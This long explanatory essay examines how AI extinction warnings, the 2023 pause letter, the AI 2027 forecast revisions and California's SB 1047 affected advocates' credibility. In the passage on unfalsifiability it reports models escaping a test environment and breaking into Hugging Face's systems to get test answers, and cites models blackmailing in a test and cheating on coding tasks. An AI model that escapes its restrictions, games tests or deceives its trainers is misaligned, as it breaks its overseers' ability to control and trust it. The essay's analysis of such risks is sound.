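Some of the angriest criticism came from scientists whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, all four responded that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary future minds, and that the harm comes from what companies do now with data, workers and automated decisions. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose paper the footnote also cites, objected that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people for one sentence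 does not imply they endorse the whole letter.

Tegmark was right about how citation works, but the objection was still awkward for the scientists who had signed. Most of the letter's critics had never accepted the case for extinction risk, so they had little trust in the letter to lose. But a journalist who called the first authors in the footnote would hear that they rejected the letter, which would make it look careless even to someone with no prior view.

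The letter's moderate text did not protect its signers from criticism from opposing sides. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems, but argued in their newsletter that the letter focused on a speculative version of each and passed over the version already hurting people. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in Time that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and its demands did not go far enough.

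On the question of hype, the institute conceded in the FAQ that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match humans at almost any task, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as present harms that deserve work, and named regulations it had supported to address them.

The May statement contained less to dispute, so critics focused on its signers and effects. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since the heads of AI companies had signed it. In a June editorial, Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people should not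 care about both kinds of risk and how they connect, and argued that the critics had overlooked how risk management works, in which even a fairly small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already mentioned malicious use and misinformation in the press release as risks to address at the same time.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

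*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of this objection. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

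This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes readers worry less about another, but weaker evidence about institutions. A regulator with ten staff, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose which risks to work on, even if everyone who works there can worry about two at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people misjudge AI systems, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

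*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support in the wider record for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate problems, because attention to those problems had held steady or grown as such talk increased. That helps the signers' case but doesn't settle it, since new AI products brought attention to every kind of AI risk after 2022, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings.

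Like most polling on AI, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about harms rather than trust in the people who warn of them, so they provide no evidence on whether people lost trust in the signers.

### What governments did afterwards

Officials noticed both documents. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote an open letter in response to the call for a pause. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI. UNESCO urged its member states to adopt its ethical framework for AI and, according to the Future of Life Institute, used the call for a pause to do so. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the May statement in her annual address that September, and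 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech the next month.

Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. Two days before it opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. This requirement resembled the oversight that the March letter had asked for, but nobody imposed the pause that the letter had also requested.

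Most of this had causes other than the signers' warnings. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 two weeks before the March letter became public. Both products alarmed officials directly and also prompted the letter. European governments had been arguing about rules for general-purpose AI since 2022. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April 2023, before the May statement. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain.

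The quotations are better evidence than the sequence of events, because they show which words officials chose to repeat. Von der Leyen and Sunak both pointed out that leading experts had signed, so the signatures still carried authority with them at least. The twelve parliamentarians called the March letter alarmist, but in the same text they did part of what its signers wanted, so harsh criticism from an official may not mean that the signers have lost influence.

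### What happened to the signers

Nobody appears to have measured how signing either document affected scientists' standing. The public record of the most famous signers shows no obvious damage.

In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee invited Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to testify at a hearing on AI regulation. All three witnesses had signed the May statement, and Bengio and Russell had also helped with the March letter. After the Bletchley summit the British government chose Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts whom about 30 countries helped nominate. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had signed in May, shared the chemistry prize.

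Prizes are a weak test of standing, because committees mostly reward work from long before 2023. Comparing signers with similar people who did not sign is a little more informative. Andrew Barto, who signed the May statement, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Richard Sutton, who did not sign and thinks fear of AI is overblown. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with LeCun, the most prominent critic of extinction warnings. The juries seem to have ignored the dispute. Congress wanted to hear from both sides of it, and the Senate heard from LeCun two months after it heard from Bengio.

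The warnings also kept some authority in academic writing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the May statement as a reason to take extinction seriously and adds that many of its signers are independent of industry. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, publicized his signature on the March letter in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). In 2025, he and Hinton both signed another statement, the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. They may not have felt much loss of standing, or may have thought it worth bearing.

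But Hinton and Bengio had built up decades of credit, so Hollander's theory predicts that they could sign without losing their standing. Nobody has tracked most of the 31,810 people who signed the March letter. If a hiring committee passed over a doctoral student because she had signed, there would be no record of the reason. Comparing the careers of signers and non-signers would not settle the question either, because people who expect trouble from their colleagues are less likely to sign. A fair test would be to show hiring committees CVs that are identical except that some of the scientists had signed the letter, some the statement and some neither.

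Speaking publicly about extinction risk has become easier in at least one workplace where it might have harmed employees' careers. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026, Neel Nanda, then still working at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, as SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Employees who expected punishment would probably have declined to take part.

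### How strange do AI researchers find the warning?

If scientists lose standing by departing from their colleagues' norms, the loss should depend on what those colleagues believe. The best source on those beliefs is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the essay on the economy of weirdness. For the fourth survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, her team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. These figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

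Respondents to the survey's general question estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version limited to the next 100 years, and others got one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Across the three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. The median on the general question was 10%, well below the mean because a minority gave very high numbers. The median had been 5% a year earlier, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues.

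The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The answers are guesses about something without precedent, and the survey paper questions how accurate experts can be about it. The sample also probably underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it drew on. Nine out of ten people did not reply. If none of the nonrespondents shared the worry, which is surely too pessimistic, the 51% would still amount to about 760 published researchers, or 4% of the addresses. The true share of worried researchers could be well below half, or above it.

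People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question before the event. They came because the subject interested them. Grace's survey asked researchers about many aspects of AI, so selection is probably much weaker there, though it may still be present. Scientific American criticised the previous survey in an article headed *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

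Grace's results are compatible with those of a Responsible AI UK survey of more than 4,000 people, although the two appear to conflict. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In Grace's survey too, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

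So a scientist who signed the May statement was saying something many colleagues would consider plausible, even if few would have put it first. The March letter went further by calling for a six-month pause. When Grace's team asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace than the current one and 34% a faster one. Only 9% chose a much slower pace, up from 5% the year before. A six-month pause might count as merely slower, and opinions had moved since 2023, but a call to stop was clearly more divisive among researchers than a warning. The calls of September 2026 to slow AI down may have changed this. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll from that October, with only 103 respondents, in which nearly 40% of AI researchers thought development of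 the most advanced systems should slow.

Colleagues may also judge the warning without knowing the argument for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic argument in AI safety that systems with very different goals would find it useful to seek power and avoid being switched off. If these experts are typical, a signer's peers could be sympathetic to the conclusion and still be unable to tell a careful advocate from a careless one.

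### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Nobody has tested this experimentally on AI scientists, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues had 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a social media post by that scientist, assigned at random. The mildest version reported a finding, others described risks or called for action in general terms, and the two strongest each asked for a particular policy.

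The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions and fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations was just as specific but did not detectably lower his credibility. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

Specificity therefore can't explain the result, although people often recommend that scientists warn about problems and leave the policies to others. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or they may have expected a climate scientist to want emission limits and suspected an ulterior motive when he wanted reactors. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could also have missed small losses of credibility. With about 200 readers per version, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference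 only if it is at least about 0.28 standard deviations, a noticeable change in how people rate someone. If a scientist lost half that much each time he spoke, the experiment might well have missed it.

Scientists' standing suffers most clearly when they take a side in an election. Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, published in 2023, reports an experiment that Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran in 2021 with more than 4,000 Americans. He told a random selection of them about the endorsement and showed the rest an unrelated item about the journal. Among Trump supporters, the news greatly reduced trust in Nature and also lowered trust in scientists generally. It also made them much less likely to request Nature's articles about vaccines when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose a little at most,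 and hardly anybody changed their mind about the candidates.

Morris's account of side-taking would predict this result for the suspicious half of an audience, but there was little gain in the other half to make up for it. The study is also one of the few experiments to connect lost trust with lost influence, because people who trusted Nature less then turned down information that might have helped them. Nature's editors discussed the study in an editorial but still defended endorsements, arguing that science has to speak out when a candidate threatens it. They accepted that doing so might not win anyone over.

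Mild partisanship seems to hurt academics' credibility less than strong partisanship. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed 3,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics whose political posts varied in strength. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible. Credibility fell steadily as the posts became more partisan in either direction, and respondents with opposing politics reacted most negatively.

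In surveys, many people say they want scientists to be involved in policy. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found in 2021 that majorities of German citizens, American citizens and climate scientists supported advocacy by climate researchers. In a later survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in 2025 by a team that Cologna led, 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public about science, but only about half thought they should advocate particular policies. People who approve of advocacy in general probably imagine scientists saying something they agree with, which may be why surveys make advocacy look safer than the experiment on Nature does.

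The May statement most resembles the general appeals in Kotcher's experiment, which did no measurable harm. It named a danger without proposing a specific remedy or siding with a party. The March letter resembles the two policy appeals, so its effect should depend on what each audience thought of a pause. AI researchers were split over the pace of development, whereas roughly two in three Americans supported a six-month pause in an April 2023 YouGov poll. A signer could therefore easily have annoyed colleagues by demanding a pause that most Americans supported.

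Neither document was partisan in 2023, so Zhang's result doesn't apply directly to either one. But politicians can make a policy partisan after scientists have endorsed it. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown, so a scientist who now signs the same request for a pause may look to some readers like an opponent of the president.

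## What happens when a predicted danger does not arrive on time?

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no date, but many people who heard about it thought the danger was only a few years off. This bothered some who shared the concern. Suppose, they argued that year, that AI capable of killing everyone is still 20 or 30 years away, and that by 2028 AI has brought many of the benefits companies promised and many of the present harms its other critics described, but nothing close to extinction. The scientists who signed would look silly, and so would the politicians who staked their reputations on repeating the warning. The real danger would only then be starting to approach, so advocates would need those politicians more than before but find them harder to persuade.

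As a remedy, they proposed that advocates keep saying that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, that it may well be more than a decade away, and that the work has to start anyway. They also wanted advocates to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms, since those researchers would look right in the meantime.

People call this "crying wolf", although the boy in Aesop's fable was lying. A forecaster who sincerely gets a date wrong has shown poor judgement, which is a smaller fault than lying in listeners' eyes, unless they suspect he picked the date to frighten them.

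The best reply in 2023 was that AI would keep improving even if the danger was far away. People in 2033 would see machines doing remarkable things and expect more, so they would be unlikely to laugh at anyone who had worried early. Others thought impressive products would have the opposite effect, because people who used a helpful and apparently harmless system every day would probably conclude that the warnings were wrong.

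In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a conference that people had begun to discount the predictions because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. A safety writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and nobody supplied one that fit. The lack of examples is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. Some people did reply with proposed rules that had very low thresholds. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had described as a potential existential risk a class of models that included some anyone could already download. This was part of a proposal for regulation rather than a forecast, but people who use those models for ordinary tasks like writing emails may not care about the difference.

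### Do nuclear war and climate change offer a precedent?

Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1940s and of climate disaster since the 1980s. Many people still take them seriously, although the worst has not happened. Some effective altruists cited this as a reason not to worry about false alarms.

The public can lose interest in a danger for years and then become concerned again. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how American interest in nuclear war collapsed after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and stayed low until about 1980. The public doesn't seem to have decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Testing had moved underground, where people could ignore it, and the Vietnam War took up activists' attention. Concern came back quickly when relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and about a million people demonstrated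 in New York in June 1982.

Both movements also had evidence that AI safety advocates lack. People knew what nuclear weapons do because two had destroyed cities. Climate scientists could show a record of smaller predictions. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 old projections of global temperature and found that 14 matched observed temperatures after accounting for actual emissions. Climate researchers who named early dates for an ice-free Arctic summer were less accurate, and opponents still quote their predictions.

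The comparison also leaves out warnings that proved wrong. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, and his name became shorthand for failed prophecy. Other scientists still gave him the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology, in 1990. He had lost credibility with much of the public but kept his standing in his profession. Ehrlich is probably the closest parallel for AI, because he predicted the decade of a disaster that had no precedent on that scale. His case suggests that a missed date can do lasting harm to a forecaster's credibility with one audience and very little with another.

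### Why are extinction warnings hard to score?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often avoid being wrong by being vague. His remedy is to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test when the forecast is human extinction.

Much depends on the kind of warning. A dated forecast is the easiest to check, though people can still argue about what it meant. Before the alarm of late 2026, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined the company's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, and expected events to clearly falsify it by the middle of 2027. But it was unclear how likely Anthropic thought the forecast was, because some of its statements implied better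 than even odds and others did not.

A forecast stated as a probability is harder to refute than a flat prediction. According to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said after the forecasts of November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would within a year leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. If none of this happens, he won't have been proved wrong, because he thought it probably wouldn't. It takes a large collection of forecasts to show whether the events someone rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. Forecasts without numbers are even harder to check. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's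 *That’s Terrifying* (2026). Unless the takeover happens, nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

Other warnings are conditional. The best-known is the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nothing that happens before somebody builds superintelligence can directly contradict it. Christiano (2026) also makes a conditional claim in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hopes that they will do better.

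Finally, a warning may lead people to prevent the danger it predicts. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed with few failures, many people concluded that the "Y2K" problem had been a panic. Some of the work may have been unnecessary, since countries that had done much less also had few failures. A successful pause on AI would lead to the same argument about whether the danger had been real, but there would be no comparison case to show what would have happened without the pause.

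Harford describes a partial solution to these problems, which is to forecast smaller AI disasters as well as huge ones, because the smaller forecasts can be checked against events. Tetlock is helping to run a project in which AI systems make these forecasts, starting with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The systems currently put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, well below the estimates of the most alarmed advocates.

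### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

The founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, made the fullest case that predictions of AI doom can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about existing AIs, and that this one predicts nothing until it is too late to check. They were not asking to see a murderous superintelligence first. They objected that the theory treats a rude chatbot as evidence of alien drives, but allows that a kind one may be playing a role. They compared this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office, on the grounds that many goals could lead someone to share food.

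Barnett and his co-authors added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen language models, or that they would be fairly easy to make friendly, and had claimed afterwards that their theory was compatible with both. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, but Barnett and his co-authors thought this behaviour looked human rather than alien.

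Readers who disagreed replied that an argument can be sound without experiments. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a sufficiently capable AI could too, and today's models might show no sign of it because they aren't yet capable enough. These readers also complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Another reader thought the alien drives were a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

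The replies show that the danger is possible, which Barnett and his co-authors had not really denied. The replies do less to explain why anyone should think it highly probable, and a record of confirmed predictions would help with that. The conditional claim is falsifiable, because the book is wrong if someone builds superintelligence and people survive, but no advocate can run that test to win an argument.

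Both sides could find support in how models behaved in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Christiano argues that this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the models did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People who had warned that AIs would break out of their restrictions to reach a goal could fairly count the incident as a successful prediction. Barnett and his co-authors could reply that they had already called cheating to get a high score a plausible risk, and that it is weak evidence of alien motives.

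### What do false alarms do to people who hear them?

Weather researchers have studied the question for decades. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, with no tornado following. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms, allowing for other influences on casualties such as storm strength. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

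Simmons and Sutter's tornado study is the strongest field evidence that false alarms increase deaths, but it doesn't imply that forecasters should warn less. They found that longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms raised them, so a weather service that cut false alarms by missing more tornadoes would not reduce casualties overall. The study compares places, so it can't prove that false alarms caused the extra deaths. It also measures deaths without showing whether residents had stopped trusting the warnings.

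In the experiments in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, with advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. Very high rates of false alarm led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of a freeze helped more, as they then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

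Other studies have found little evidence of the effect. In the summer of 1996, South Carolina officials ordered coastal residents to evacuate for two hurricanes, and both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States about tornadoes. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they did.

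False alarms can make people less responsive to later warnings, but not reliably, and a moderate number may do little harm. But people in Alabama believe in tornadoes. They have seen the damage, they get several warnings a year, and sheltering takes half an hour. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and an official who acts on a warning of one may have to hold back a whole industry. People with no experience of the danger can judge a warning only by the source's record and their own sense of what is plausible, so a missed date may damage the source's credibility more than a false siren would in Alabama.

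The finding about probabilities may carry over better, at least to people who pay attention. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw forecasts for many nights and could learn what a given chance of frost meant, whereas someone who hears "20% within a year" once, in a headline, gets no such practice.

### How did the AI 2027 forecasts change?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, became the most prominent test case. It described AI automating programming, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence in 2027, with human extinction in one of two endings. JD Vance mentioned it in an interview the next month. Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. In a note added that November, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

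It is easy to confuse the most likely year for an event with the year by which it will probably have happened. A hypothetical forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the remaining 55% thinly over later years. This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also that the event will probably happen in 2030 or later.

Many people thought AI progress had disappointed after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell short of its publicity. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the doomers' predictions had been wrong. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian edition of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, reports both remarks.

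Garrison Lovely interviewed Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. She worried that aggressive dates were setting some AI safety people up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. She expected critics to say, once 2027 had come and gone, that nobody should listen to these people again. She thought that would be unfair to anyone who had since changed their mind or had only ever given the date a 20% chance, but she still expected a big loss of credibility, even for people who had never given a short date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same fable in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He feared that premature claims about AGI would leave nobody listening when AGI did arrive.

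At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model. Its central dates were May 2031 for AI that could take over programming and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the change "backpedaling", and the headline of HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) said that the expert behind the bleak prediction had changed his mind. Comparing 2027 with 2031 exaggerated the change, because 2027 had been a most likely year and 2031 was a central estimate.

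In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The forecasts then began to shorten. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 and noted that the group had promised to update in both directions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

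On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The update put the speed-up from AI at a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now thought that, unless companies deliberately slowed down, 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. They also said that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons.

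The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in the same month. The headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, quotes an expert's admission of error. Here forecasters were apologising for having been too calm, which is the opposite of crying wolf.

Sceptics had grounds for doubting the evidence behind the new dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had redacted the most important data in METR's report as proprietary, and that METR's access depends on the company's goodwill. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. The report gave an outsider who distrusted the group in January little reason to change his mind.

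### Does admitting a mistake help?

Some readers respect people who correct themselves. For *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek asked thousands of American adults to judge scientists whose findings other researchers had tried to repeat. The scientists' reputations depended more on how they responded to the new evidence than on whether the original finding held up. The scientists described had no political opponents, though, and were not asking anyone to halt an industry.

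Reactions to the AI 2027 revisions were mixed. Isshiki, who edits a Japanese technology site and wrote the report on the later dates, had first thought the scenario close to fortune-telling. He warmed to the new model because it showed how uncertain the dates were, and recommended it as a thought experiment, though not as a fixed future. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the delay and told business readers to prepare for disruption anyway. A revision also gives opponents something to quote, such as eWeek's word "backpedaling". But Sacks and Krishnan had declared the predictions wrong before the group published its new model, so keeping quiet about the later dates would not have protected the group from their criticism.

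Forecasters who never revise in public can do well for a while. Harford writes that Roger Babson, an American economic forecaster of the early twentieth century, built his reputation largely by advertising his successes. People who predict that nothing dramatic will happen, including sceptics of AI progress, seem to lose less credibility when they are wrong, perhaps because nobody had to act on their advice. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The public, AI researchers and especially "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitics, had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists occasions from 2019 onwards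 when Pinker doubted that the next models would be much more capable.

Nobody appears to have measured trust in the AI Futures Project before and after any of its revisions, so we can only guess whether candour helped it. Officials, at least, are still listening to warnings about AI. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey published in September 2026, in which dozens of current and former US officials gave at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI. That November, EU leaders invited Geoffrey Hinton to brief them. He had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, and hospitals are still short of radiologists. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed both Hinton's earlier predictions and his 10% figure for extinction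 as unscientific, but the leaders still wanted to hear from Hinton. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded that Congress urgently pause advanced AI, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

This does not refute the 2023 worry that the alarm would look foolish if AI advanced slowly, because AI has advanced quickly and frightening incidents have kept the subject in the news. Many people outside politics never took the warnings seriously, so they had no trust in the forecasters to lose. For example, the audience at a talk by a left-wing technology critic laughed when Wennerberg asked why activists who worry about extinction and opponents of data centres had so little to do with each other.

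The next test is whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. If it doesn't, many of the alarmed forecasters will have been wrong together, because most of them know one another and many now rely on the same METR report. Toner's fear about people who never named a date will then apply with more force. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half. He thinks any plan that needs more time than that is bad, and so is a plan with no fallback if 2027 turns out to be ordinary.

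## Did the fight over California's SB 1047 use up influence or build it?

A forecaster who misses a date mainly damages his own credibility. Advocates who sponsor a bill also ask legislators to take a difficult vote and companies to accept new duties, so a defeat could use up other people's patience as well. The best-documented defeat is SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. People who worked on it still disagree about whether the attempt left AI safety advocates weaker or stronger.

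### What the bill required

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, to be built if the state later found the money.

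The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Legislative staff estimated in June 2024 that the computing threshold was about ten times what had been used to train any existing model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments.

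The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Information from a model didn't count if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere.

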